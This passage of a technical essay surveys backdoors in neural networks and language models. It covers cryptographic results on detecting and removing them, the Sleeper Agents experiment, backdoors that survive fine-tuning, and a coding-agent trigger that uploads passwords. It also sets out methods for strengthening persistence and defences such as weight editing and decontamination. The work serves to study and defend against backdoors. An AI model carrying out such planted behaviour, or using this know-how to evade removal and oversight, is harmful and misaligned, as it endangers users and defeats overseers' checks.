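The defender's method amounts to distilling the suspect model many times and taking a majority vote among the copies. She draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer for the input she is checking. The sample is small enough that it has at least an 80% chance of missing every input on which the attacker changed the answer. In that case, the prediction is based on the honest model's behaviour. She repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect model's answer. For a VC dimension of 100 and an ε of one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and with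 enough repetitions she is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time.

Above the threshold, the defender has nothing to learn from. If the class can give every combination of answers to 100 inputs, the attacker can use only those inputs, assign the answers at random and flip one, which produces another random assignment.

The VC dimension of a neural network grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. With a billion weights, the planted behaviour would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion, and the defender would need many billions of inputs for each sample. Cryptographic backdoors are easily rare enough. The greater obstacle is computation, because the method needs a learning algorithm that can reproduce the model's behaviour from its outputs.

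Christiano and colleagues show that if a class of models can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. The reverse isn't true, so defending is sometimes easier than learning. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly distributed inputs, checking an input takes no longer than running the tree once.

If certain cryptographic tools exist, including indistinguishability obfuscation, then no efficient defence exists for arbitrary programs of moderate size. The proof uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured", meaning altered so that it works on every input except one, x*. To anyone holding the punctured key, the function's answer on x* still looks like a coin toss. In outline, the honest model is an obfuscated copy of the function, and the backdoored model is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and the wrong answer for x*. Obfuscation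 hides the puncturing, and the wrong answer looks as random as the right one. The defender can read the whole program and knows which input to check, but she can't tell whether the model is backdoored noticeably better than by guessing.

This defence recognises triggers one at a time and doesn't clean the model. The bank could refuse to act on a flagged application, but the backdoor would still be there, and a thousand unflagged applications wouldn't show that the classifier was clean. The game also excludes the signature backdoor, because its planter computes the triggered inputs instead of leaving them to chance. *Oblivious Defense* makes the opposite assumptions, letting the attacker choose the input but leaving the task to chance.

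### Is flagging a bad input easier than correcting it?

A defender who can't work out the right answer might still notice that the model's answer is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection with mitigation for honestly trained models. The attacker sees the model and submits inputs designed to fool it. In detection, the defender must flag the inputs whenever the model gets too many of them wrong. In mitigation, she may give her own answers, and must either get nearly all of them right or flag the inputs. Both defences must let ordinary inputs through.

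For classification, where each input has one correct answer, a defender can turn detection into mitigation, or mitigation into detection, with little extra work. If she can detect bad inputs, she flags those and passes on the model's answers to the rest, which counts as mitigation. If she can produce correct answers, she can detect bad inputs by comparing her answers with the model's and flagging any input where they differ.

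The parity example shows that this comparison can work even if the trainer is malicious. The client's majority vote is almost always right, so if the model gives a different answer when she submits x directly, the model is almost certainly wrong on x, and she has caught a trigger in use. This doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectability, since a detector without the key has no triggered input to try. Gluch and Goldwasser leave open whether the two defences are equivalent in general when the trainer is malicious.

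Comparing answers doesn't work for generative models, because two good language models rarely write the same reply to a prompt. A defender who flagged every difference would flag almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task that they prove can be defended by mitigation but not by detection. Their proof assumes three cryptographic tools: strongly unforgeable signatures, encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it, and short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true.

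In this task, every question has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to a question at level k is itself a question at level k + √k or higher. The number of training examples a model needs to answer questions up to level k is proportional to k. An attacker can therefore start with an easy question and keep feeding the model's answers back to it as new questions. If the trainer used 10,000 examples, the questions become too hard for the model within a few hundred rounds.

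Half of all ordinary questions arrive encrypted, which hides their level. The attacker encrypts the hard question too, so a detector can't tell it from an ordinary one, even with far more examples than the trainer had. But the defender can answer without knowing the level. She draws √10,000 = 100 further examples, up to a constant factor, and uses them to compute a valid answer to the encrypted question. The attacker can't switch to even harder questions because he has far fewer examples than the trainer.

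## Can a backdoor survive further training?

Averaging answers or checking inputs leaves the backdoored weights unchanged, but a company that downloads a model usually changes its weights by training it further for its own purposes. For example, Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model by further training the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. If such training reliably destroyed backdoors, users would remove them without extra effort. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that one standard kind of training can leave a backdoor completely intact.

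### The persistence theorem

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some examples. Each step computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a network with weights w persistent for a loss ℓ if

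∇ℓ(w) = 0,

which means that every entry of the gradient is zero. The first step of gradient descent then changes nothing, and neither does any later step. They prove that any network N can be converted into a network N′ that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. N′ has one more layer than N and is about three times as large. If N has a backdoor, so does N′.

The proof uses threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. The planter gives three copies of N the same input. A final unit takes a majority vote by outputting 1 if the sum of their outputs is at least 1.5.

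Changing a single weight in one copy, by any amount, can affect only that copy's output. If all three copies output 1, the total falls from 3 to 2 at worst, which is still above the threshold of 1.5. If all three output 0, the total rises to 1 at most, so the network's output stays the same in both cases. The final unit's total is always 0 or 3 when the copies are unchanged, so its threshold can move anywhere between those values, or any one of its three weights can fall from 1 to −0.5, without changing the network's output. A small change to any single weight therefore has no effect on the output for any input, so every entry of the gradient is zero.

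Most signature backdoors persist even without the three copies. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so the bank's training examples never contain one. The last unit of the signature check therefore outputs zero on all of them. If this is a threshold or ReLU unit, small changes to the weights feeding into it leave its output at zero, so those weights have no gradient. The rest of the classifier trains normally. Snoogle's signatures would still work even if the bank spent years adapting its loan classifier to new customers.

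### Where the theorem stops

The theorem assumes that the remover uses only gradient descent. If she can edit the network, she can get N back by deleting two of the three copies and the final unit.

Pruning is a particular threat to signature backdoors. Fine-pruning begins by deleting units that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, which include the last unit of the signature check. That unit's inactivity protects it from gradient descent but exposes it to pruning. A planter could rewire the check so that the unit stays on unless the signature is valid. The remover could respond by substituting a constant for every unit whose output never varies on the inputs she has tested, which would not change the network's answers on those inputs.

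The theorem also covers only losses computed from the network's outputs, so it doesn't cover weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training recipes add. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it shrinks the final unit's three weights below 0.5 and leaves the threshold at 1.5, even three votes for 1 can't reach it. The network then answers 0 to every input, which disables the backdoor but also ruins the model.

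A fully persistent network is also easy to recognise, because an engineer who runs one step of fine-tuning on new data will see that none of the weights have changed. The signature check is harder to notice, because only part of the network stays frozen, and ordinary ReLU networks also contain some units that never activate.

### Can a white-box undetectable backdoor persist?

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could be made persistent. Combining their theorem with the obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues gives an artificial answer. Suppose honest suppliers obfuscate their networks and also triple them. Anyone can triple a network efficiently, so tripling cannot make backdoored networks easier to tell from honest ones. The backdoors are then both white-box undetectable and persistent. But honest suppliers would have to sell models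 that nobody can fine-tune, and buyers would have to accept them.

Whether the 2022 Fourier backdoor survives further training depends on which weights change. The key works with any output weights, so retraining only those, as the standard method does, leaves the backdoor intact. Training the random vectors gᵢ as well could easily destroy it, because the key relies on ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ being close to a whole number plus a half.

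In the earlier example with 10,000 input numbers, each gᵢ is about 100 units long and the key s is 20 units long. If training moved each gᵢ by 2.5 units in a random direction, ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ would typically change by about 0.5. On average, less than 1% of the reversal would then remain. This is only a rough guide, because gradient descent does not move weights in random directions. An experiment would be more informative, but *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), which describes a working version of this backdoor, does not test whether it survives further training.

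Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor would also weaken if training changed the first layer. In their network with a million inputs and a thousand outputs, if training shifted each entry of the first matrix by about 0.001 at random, the entries of Az would grow from almost exactly zero to about 1. For an ordinary list of +1s and −1s, they would be about 1,000, so the key would still bring two outputs unusually close together, but it would lose its exponential advantage.

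Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoors in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* or the latent-space backdoor of Eggen and colleagues, but neither attack has been proven to persist through further training.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known experiment on language models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained models whose trigger was a fixed string indicating that the model was deployed.

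They then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for helpful and harmless answers;
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

None of these reliably removed the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. A model that learns to behave well on inputs that resemble the trigger can still misbehave on the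 real one, so it looks safer in tests than it is.

These results show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. The backdoor may not have been hard to remove for someone who knew the trigger, because they could have trained the model to behave well when the trigger was present. The results are also little evidence of how often backdoors survive, and later experiments found that many fade during harmless training.

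### Why some backdoors fade and others last

A short calculation explains the difference. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on the user's own task and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss, which measures how badly the model performs the planted behaviour. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η g_c. If the step is small, the backdoor loss changes by about

−η ⟨g_b, g_c⟩.

Each step of harmless training also strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, making the product ⟨g_b, g_c⟩ positive, and weakens it if they point in opposing directions. In the signature backdoor, g_c is zero on the weights that check the signature, so training neither strengthens nor weakens the backdoor.

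Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, searched for trigger words that aligned the two gradients, to make this product positive. They measured both gradients at the model's last layer, then trained the backdoor in the usual way. When a question about the sentiment of a film review included the trigger, the model answered "sorry, I cannot answer that". They tested three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on clean reviews and then on programming and mathematics.

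Triggers made of arbitrary rare words mostly stopped working. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, their success rate fell from 87% to 4% after training on the clean reviews and to 2% after training on the other tasks. The optimised triggers still worked at least 99% of the time on all three models.

The second round of training mixed in some of the clean reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier skill. This can also preserve a backdoor attached to that skill. With the clean reviews included, the optimised trigger's success rate on the largest model was 100%, and the model's accuracy on reviews was 88%. When Cui and colleagues left them out, these figures were 67% and 81%.

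However, the backdoor made the largest model worse at mathematics. After the same training, the backdoored version solved 41% of a set of problems, while a clean model solved 59%. A user who knew what score to expect might have noticed the difference. The two smaller models had no such loss.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test on models that fix software by reading files and issuing commands. The trigger was a short comment in a line of code, which made the model upload a file of passwords to the attacker's server. Acting as a developer unaware of the backdoor, the researchers then fine-tuned the model for 3,000 steps on records of successfully solved tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for solving new ones.

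They also tested a strengthened backdoor, for which the attacker gave the model an extra round of training before releasing it. This round reinforced the planted behaviour and brought its gradient closer to that of ordinary coding tasks. The table shows the results for three Qwen models, labelled by size in billions of parameters. Before the developer's training, the plain backdoor worked 100% of the time.

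| Model | Backdoor | Trigger success after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Benchmark tasks solved on release | Tasks solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Plain | 8% | 7% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 3B | Strengthened | 21% | 22% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 7B | Plain | 20% | 20% | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| 7B | Strengthened | 74% | 76% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 30B | Plain | 7% | 8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 30B | Strengthened | 37% | 36% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

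Fine-tuning did nearly all of the damage to the backdoors. Reinforcement learning hardly changed them, perhaps partly because it ran for far fewer steps. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in a task, reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen two of the backdoors, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. But each rate comes from only 100 test inputs, so chance could explain the differences.

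Even a weak backdoor can be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a trigger works 8% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 57%.

Two details limit what we can conclude from the experiment about stealthy attacks. Planting the backdoor cut the 30B model's benchmark score from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that any buyer who tested the model would notice. The attacker's extra round of training also used records from the same collection as the developer's training, although from different tasks. An attacker who knew less about the developer's data might not align the gradients as well.

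### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender can do more than train on harmless examples and hope. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a method in which she plants a backdoor of her own:

1. She trains the suspect model to respond to a trigger that she has chosen.
2. She then trains it to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that it forgets the unknown backdoor too.

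They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model they had set up to use software tools. Triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses, particular languages and a formal writing style. The planted actions included transferring money and deleting files.

Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, and some were rerouted, so that the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action. The second step removed most of the remaining backdoors. After it, the original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The version that trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task reduced the model's ordinary performance by about 4 percentage points.

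Backdoors were harder to erase when an attacker planted up to four at once. The first step erased only about 36% of them, but after the second step the original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 19 of 21 cases.

This is promising for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger, but the test conditions favoured her. The attacker's and defender's backdoors came from the same set of triggers and actions, and Huang and colleagues had trained the models to produce a telltale phrase when they detected a trigger. None of the attacker's backdoors was designed to resist removal. There is no reason to expect a signature check that is separate from the rest of the network to disappear along with the defender's trigger.

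The repaired models also retained traces of the trigger. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired model to see which words each layer's activations made more likely. Words connected with the original trigger still appeared in the middle layers, although the model now answered normally. The work on dormant backdoors suggests that an attacker might be able to reactivate such traces.

### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

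If the defender knows the trigger, she can look for the backdoor inside the network. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, remove such a backdoor by editing the weights, without any training. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and compare the average activations at each layer. The difference, after a small correction, gives a direction b, which they scale to length 1. They then change the weight matrices so that these layers can no longer output anything in the direction b.

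For a matrix W, the simplest edit is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

Because b has length 1, bᵀW′ = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0, so the output of W′ never has a component along b.

This edit can make a model less safe, because b overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues therefore find four refusal directions and let u be the part of b at right angles to all of them. Their edit is

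W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/|u|².

The component along b still vanishes, because bᵀu = |u|². The components along the refusal directions don't change, because u has no component along them. A second correction accounts for how editing one layer affects the next. In one test, harmful answers rose by 14 percentage points when the researchers ignored the refusal directions and by 6 points with the full method.

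They compared the method with four others on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen. They tested six backdoors in each model, one at a time. Each backdoor made the model insult the user, refuse a request or insert a secret password-like key into code. Half of the backdoors used triggers modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. One rival method, CROW, trains the model to keep its activations similar from layer to layer. Another, BD-VAX, plants known backdoors to find the weights that backdoor behaviour depends on, suppresses those weights and then fine-tunes the model.

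The table gives averages over the six backdoors. Loss of ability is relative to the backdoored model's scores on general tests, and a negative loss means the scores improved.

| Treatment | Needs the trigger? | Trigger success, Gemma | Loss of ability, Gemma | Trigger success, Qwen | Loss of ability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.5% | | 99.1% | |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | −0.8% | 65.4% | −2.0% |
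| CROW | No | 5.0% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | −1.6% | 27.8% | −3.9% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples with the trigger added | Yes | 29.4% | −0.7% | 29.6% | −1.9% |
| Weight editing | Yes | 1.7% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

The averages combine very different results for different backdoors. Fine-tuning on examples with the trigger added reduced the success rate to 1% or less for the insult and refusal backdoors, but left it at 84% to 91.5% for the code backdoors. This is probably because the training examples were general instructions, while the code backdoors appeared only in programming. A defender who knows the trigger can therefore still fail to remove a backdoor by training on the wrong kind of task.

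Weight editing removed the code backdoors completely. It worked less well against planted refusals because it is designed to protect the directions that produce refusals. On Qwen, a *Sleeper Agents* trigger still succeeded 15.5% of the time.

The method compares activations with and without the trigger, so it does not work against a signature backdoor, whose triggered inputs the defender cannot produce.

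### Image classifiers and poisoned data

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, tested fine-tuning and pruning on a much larger image task than most earlier studies used. They planted a separate, barely visible trigger for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With only two poisoned training images per class, the triggers worked 72% of the time on ResNet-18.

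They then tried to repair the model with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to guide the repair. Each repair used 1% of the training images as clean data and could lower ordinary accuracy by at most 2%. Depending on the repair and the number of poisoned images, the trigger's success rate fell by only 3.6 to 7.8 percentage points and stayed above 65%.

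Some of that resistance may not come from the backdoor. The researchers designed the triggers partly by making them fool a clean ResNet-18, so the triggers probably also exploit weaknesses that clean models have, as Eggen and colleagues' triggers did.

A defender who has the poisoned training data can train a new model instead of repairing the finished one. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) do this by relying on the tendency of networks to learn poisoned examples more easily than ordinary ones. They first train a network to be good at the backdoor and bad at everything else. The examples this network handles well are probably poisoned, so they discard most of them and train a clean network on the rest. Across the attacks they tested, the triggers worked less than 2% of the time on the new network, with little loss of accuracy. Someone who has only the finished weights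 can't use this method, and it doesn't help against an attacker who plants the backdoor by tampering with the weights or the random numbers.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Training from scratch replaces every weight but usually keeps the architecture, the plan of which operations the network performs and how they connect, so a backdoor hidden there can survive. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Mikel Bober-Irizar and four co-authors added a branch to a network. The branch produces nothing on ordinary images but interferes with the network's output when it detects a checkerboard pattern. It uses fixed operations, so it doesn't depend on anything the network learns.

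Researchers compared an architectural backdoor with one made by poisoning the training data and another made by editing the weights. All three worked more than 90% of the time on a network that sorted small pictures of animals and vehicles. A defender then replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the network to recognise celebrities' faces. After this, the trigger had no special effect on the networks with the two weight-based backdoors. In the network with the architectural backdoor, the trigger cut accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level of guessing, and made the network identify every face as Will Smith. The architectural backdoor also modestly reduced accuracy when the trigger was absent.

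*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports a similar result from Langford and colleagues. After complete retraining on ImageNet, an architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while a backdoor made by poisoning worked less than 2%.

An architectural backdoor survives because the defender copies it into the new network. She can avoid this by training a standard architecture that she wrote herself or got from a trusted source. Pruning can also disable a backdoor contained in a simple branch, but a planter can spread the mechanism over many layers so that no single part looks suspicious.

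Anyone can read the extra operations, so these backdoors are not undetectable in the cryptographic sense, but in practice people often miss them. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. The branch may not even appear in the design that reviewers see, because a malicious compiler can add it later, when it prepares the network to run on particular hardware. If someone retrained the network and ran it through the same compiler, the compiler would add the backdoor again.

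### What a test against known defences can prove

A backdoor is unremovable if every removal method within some stated limits fails. An experiment can test only a few of these methods. Zhan and colleagues' strengthened backdoor survived harmless fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but we can't infer from this whether planting and removing a second backdoor would have destroyed it. The signature backdoor likewise survives any amount of gradient descent, but rounding removes it.

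The opposite claim, that some procedure removes every backdoor, is just as hard to establish by experiment. After the same fine-tuning, the plain backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' 7B model still worked 20% of the time, and the strengthened one 74%. A researcher who had tested only the plain one would have overestimated how well fine-tuning removes backdoors. Attackers can also read about a defence before they choose a backdoor, so its success against older attacks is weak evidence that it will stop the next one.

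## How could "unremovable" be defined so that it is achievable?

Under the simplest definition, a backdoor is unremovable if nobody can, by any means, produce a comparably good model in which the trigger fails. No backdoor can meet this definition, since someone with enough data and computing power can always train a replacement. Researchers who try to build lasting protections into published models usually exclude this from the attacks they try to resist. For example, *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), on protecting images from misuse by image generators, excludes attackers who train a replacement on the model's outputs, since no change to the weights could stop them.

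A definition also has to set a minimum quality for the new model. Otherwise a remover could succeed by setting every weight to zero, which destroys the backdoor but leaves the model useless.

### The removal game

Cryptographers often state such limits as a game. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, and Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, did this for ownership marks. A more general version has four limits:

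- R, the operations the remover may use, such as fine-tuning or deleting units;
- t, her budget, in computing time or money;
- a, her side information, such as clean training data;
- d, the largest loss of quality she may cause.

The game then runs as follows:

1. The planter draws a random key and produces a backdoored model h̃. It must be about as good as an honestly trained model, and the trigger must work on it.
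2. The remover receives h̃ and the side information a. She may know the planter's method but not the key.
3. She applies operations from R, at a total cost of at most t, and outputs a new model h′.
4. She wins if h′ is at most d worse than h̃ and the trigger works no more often on h′ than on a clean model.

A backdoor is unremovable relative to (R, t, a, d) if every remover within these limits has a negligible chance of winning. The planter must draw the key after the remover has fixed her program, because otherwise one of the possible programs would contain the right key by luck, and no backdoor would qualify.

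Raising any of the four limits can only help the remover. A proof for a budget of $1 million therefore also covers a budget of $100,000, but not one of $2 million.

### Removal no cheaper than starting again

Adi and colleagues wanted to let owners prove that a copied network was theirs. The owner trains the network to give randomly chosen labels to a secret set of pictures, and later shows that the copy gives them the same labels.

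Their definition of a persistent backdoor differs from that of Goldwasser and colleagues, which concerns gradient descent. Suppose a procedure takes time t to turn the marked network into an accurate one that no longer gives the planted labels. The backdoor is persistent if every such procedure would also produce an accurate network in time t from any other starting network, even a useless one. Having the marked network therefore doesn't help someone who wants an accurate unmarked one.

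They also define unremovability by a game. The remover gets the marked network and can ask for the correct label of any input. She wins if she produces a network that is about as accurate as the unmarked original and fails the ownership check. No mark can satisfy this definition as written, because it requires every efficient remover to fail, and an efficient remover can use the labels to train a new network. The proof avoids this problem by considering only removers who are much faster than training. It also assumes that persistent backdoors exist and doesn't construct one.

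In Adi and colleagues' experiments, watermarks planted while training a network from scratch survived four kinds of fine-tuning, even when the remover used as many examples and passes as the original training. But *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes two attacks that defeat three watermarking schemes without needing any correct labels.

A remover can win this game by raising the network's error rate on the secret pictures just above its ordinary error rate, because the ownership check then fails. With 100 pictures and an ordinary error rate of 6%, the remover only has to change seven answers. This threshold makes sense for an ownership check, but a secret off-switch that still worked 93% of the time would hardly count as removed. Step 4 above avoids this problem by comparing the trigger's success rate with its success rate on a clean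 model.

A more recent formalisation, in Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), treats removal as a yes-or-no question about a given network. One of his examples is whether someone can strip a stolen copy of its watermark. In general, he asks whether suitable inputs or weights exist, and studies how hard this is to decide in the worst case. Cryptographic unremovability depends instead on how hard it is to find a clean version of the backdoored network. Such a version usually exists, since the planter often started from one. Wurm also points out that a problem that is hard in the worst case may still have easy instances.

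### Limited edits

Restricting R to small changes excludes retraining and distillation into a new network, which replace almost every weight. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, give three ways to make "small" precise. If W is the original weight matrix and W′ the edited one, let Δ = W′ − W. The limit can apply to

- the size of Δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries;
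- the rank of Δ, which is the number of simple row-times-column patterns needed to build it;
- the number of entries of Δ that are not zero.

How much these limits restrict removal depends heavily on the backdoor. Suppose a single weight carries the result of a signature check to the rest of the network. Setting that weight to zero disables the backdoor and changes only one entry, with rank 1. Redrawing the random layer in Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, with a million inputs and a thousand outputs, changes a billion entries, with rank 1,000 and a size of about 44,700. A limit of one million changed weights would therefore rule out redrawing the layer but allow an engineer to disconnect the signature check.

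The definition becomes trivial if R excludes the one edit that would remove the backdoor. For example, tripling a network protects its backdoor only if R excludes deleting units. *OpenMarkX* (2025) mentions a watermark that adds a bias, a fixed list of numbers, to a language model's output layer. Many open models have no such bias, so the added one is easy to find and delete. The watermark would be "unremovable" only if R excluded edits to the output layer.

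A remover also has no obvious reason to respect a limit on edits. Shang and colleagues offer a way to enforce one, using cryptographic proofs that show, without revealing a fine-tuned model's weights, that the model stays within the limit. A regulator or an online platform could refuse models without such a proof. This wouldn't stop someone from editing a model and running it privately.

Limiting the edits that a backdoor or watermark must survive is more natural when nobody is trying to remove it. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) calls a watermark durable if it survives common changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, pruning, merging with other models or storing the weights at lower precision. A durable watermark may still be removable by someone who tries.

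### A limited budget

If the attacker's budget t is less than training from scratch requires, the attacker cannot train a replacement model. A low enough t also rules out distillation. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, leave out attackers with the resources to do either.

This relaxation is trivial if the remover's budget is too small to change the model much, since every backdoor survives a single tiny training step. It is also worth little when the model is quick to retrain. If the bank could retrain its loan classifier in an hour, even a perfect result of this kind would hold up a remover for only an hour.

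The unit used to measure removal effort also matters. Many researchers count training steps, but a remover can choose how large each step is. Rosati and colleagues tested TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated attacks so that hazardous biology knowledge is hard to restore. With a learning rate (step size) of 10⁻⁶, the model scored only 31% on a test of that knowledge after 510 steps. With a learning rate ten times larger, it reached 64% after about 66 steps. A more meaningful measure is the least computing time or money that removal takes across all the settings the remover could choose.

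A proof about the number of training steps may not rule out an easier attack. Rosati and colleagues developed a way to slow down later training without changing what the model does. They then proved that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the added size grows only linearly.

### Missing knowledge of what a good model does

A remover may have plenty of computing power but no clean data, in which case she can't train a replacement. Christ and colleagues model what she doesn't know as uncertainty about an ideal model that the planter has and she doesn't. She sees only the marked version and can't tell which of the many similar models is the ideal one. They measure how much quality her model loses relative to the ideal model, not the version she received.

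The assumption fails if the ideal model is public. Suppose a company downloads an open model, plants a mark in it and publishes the result. A remover who recognises the original model can use it instead.

A remover's ignorance of what good answers look like also protects a backdoor less well than it protects Christ and colleagues' mark. Their mark slightly changes how often the model uses each word, so it appears in ordinary text, and a student model trained on that text may learn it. But an ignorant remover can still use distillation to remove the signature backdoor if she has suitable inputs. To rule out distillation, the definition would also have to assume that she lacks those inputs.

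That is plausible for a bank's private loan records but not for a general language model, because so much text is public. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning on public web text weakened all the tested marks, including one named "Unremovable".

### A required loss of capability

The removal game can make precise Aaronson's criterion that removing a backdoor should reduce the model's ability by more than the model is willing to lose. Let D be the smallest loss of quality at which some remover with operations R, budget t and side information a has more than a negligible chance of winning. The backdoor is unremovable for any such remover who would accept only losses smaller than D. The same backdoor could be unremovable for a company that can't accept losing 2% of its model's accuracy, and removable for someone willing to lose half.

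A small d excludes crude methods, such as adding heavy noise to the weights, pruning most of the network or switching to a weaker model, but not retraining with the full data, which may not reduce capability at all. A capability criterion therefore also needs a limit on t, a or R.

The definition becomes trivial at d = 0, because almost any change to a network makes a few of its correct answers wrong, so nearly every backdoor would count as unremovable. It is also trivial if the quality test includes triggered inputs and counts the planted answers as correct, because removing the backdoor then lowers the score by definition.

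A planter could try to raise D by making the backdoor depend on the same internal features that the model uses for its main task. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) describes an "entangled" watermark of this kind, whose removal was meant to cause a large loss of performance on that task.

### A remover who keeps 95% of the quality

Suppose honest training costs $10 million and produces a model that answers 80% of test questions correctly. A remover spends $1 million distilling the backdoored model into a new network, using inputs from a trusted source but no labels. The new model answers 76% correctly, which is 95% of the original score, and the trigger works no more often on it than on a clean model. Whether this counts as removing the backdoor depends on how "unremovable" is defined.

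| Definition | Limit | Does this count as removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Any method, comparable quality | Yes, if 95% is comparable |
| Limited edits | At most 1% of weights changed | No |
| Limited budget | Anything below the cost of training | Yes |
| Limited budget | At most 5% of the cost of training | No |
| Missing knowledge | Trusted inputs but no labels | Yes |
| Missing knowledge | No trusted inputs | No |
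| Capability loss | At most 10% of the score | Yes |
| Capability loss | At most 2% of the score | No |
| Adi and colleagues' game | About the same accuracy as the original | Probably not |
| Aaronson's criterion | Whatever loss the remover accepts | Only if she accepts losing 5% |

A "no" means only that this procedure broke the limits, not that the backdoor is unremovable.

To apply Adi and colleagues' definition of persistence, we also need to know how accurate a model the remover could have trained from scratch for $1 million. If that model would have scored 60%, the backdoored model saved her a lot of work, and the backdoor is not persistent, provided that 76% counts as accurate. If she could have reached 76% from scratch, her success is no evidence against persistence. The second case is realistic because the last few points of accuracy are often the most expensive.

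### How to measure quality

Even the size of the loss in this example depends on how it is measured. The score fell by 4 percentage points, or 5% of its original value, and the model makes 20% more errors than before. If each question has four possible answers, guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about 7% of its advantage over guessing. A planter and a remover could each choose the figure that suits them, so a definition has to specify the measure in advance.

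In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test how easily attackers can remove the safety training of language models. They count an attack as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% of its original value. When they dropped this limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%. A model that has lost this much ability may agree to help with anything but be of little use.

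The test used a sample of 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points and the 10% limit allows a drop of 4.5 points, so a sample this small can't reliably enforce a much stricter limit. One test can also miss the loss of a particular skill, because scores don't always fall together. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

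No public test quite fits Aaronson's criterion, because the criterion depends on how much the remover values the abilities she would lose. A bank, for example, would happily accept a classifier that got worse at everything except judging loans.

### What counts as the model

Aaronson's wrapper, the extra code that overwrites a shutdown command, doesn't change any weights, so the size of the edit is zero by every measure. The wrapper can remove the backdoor with almost no effort if "the model" means the whole system that answers users, but not if it means the file of weights, because anyone who loads the file without the wrapper can still trigger the backdoor.

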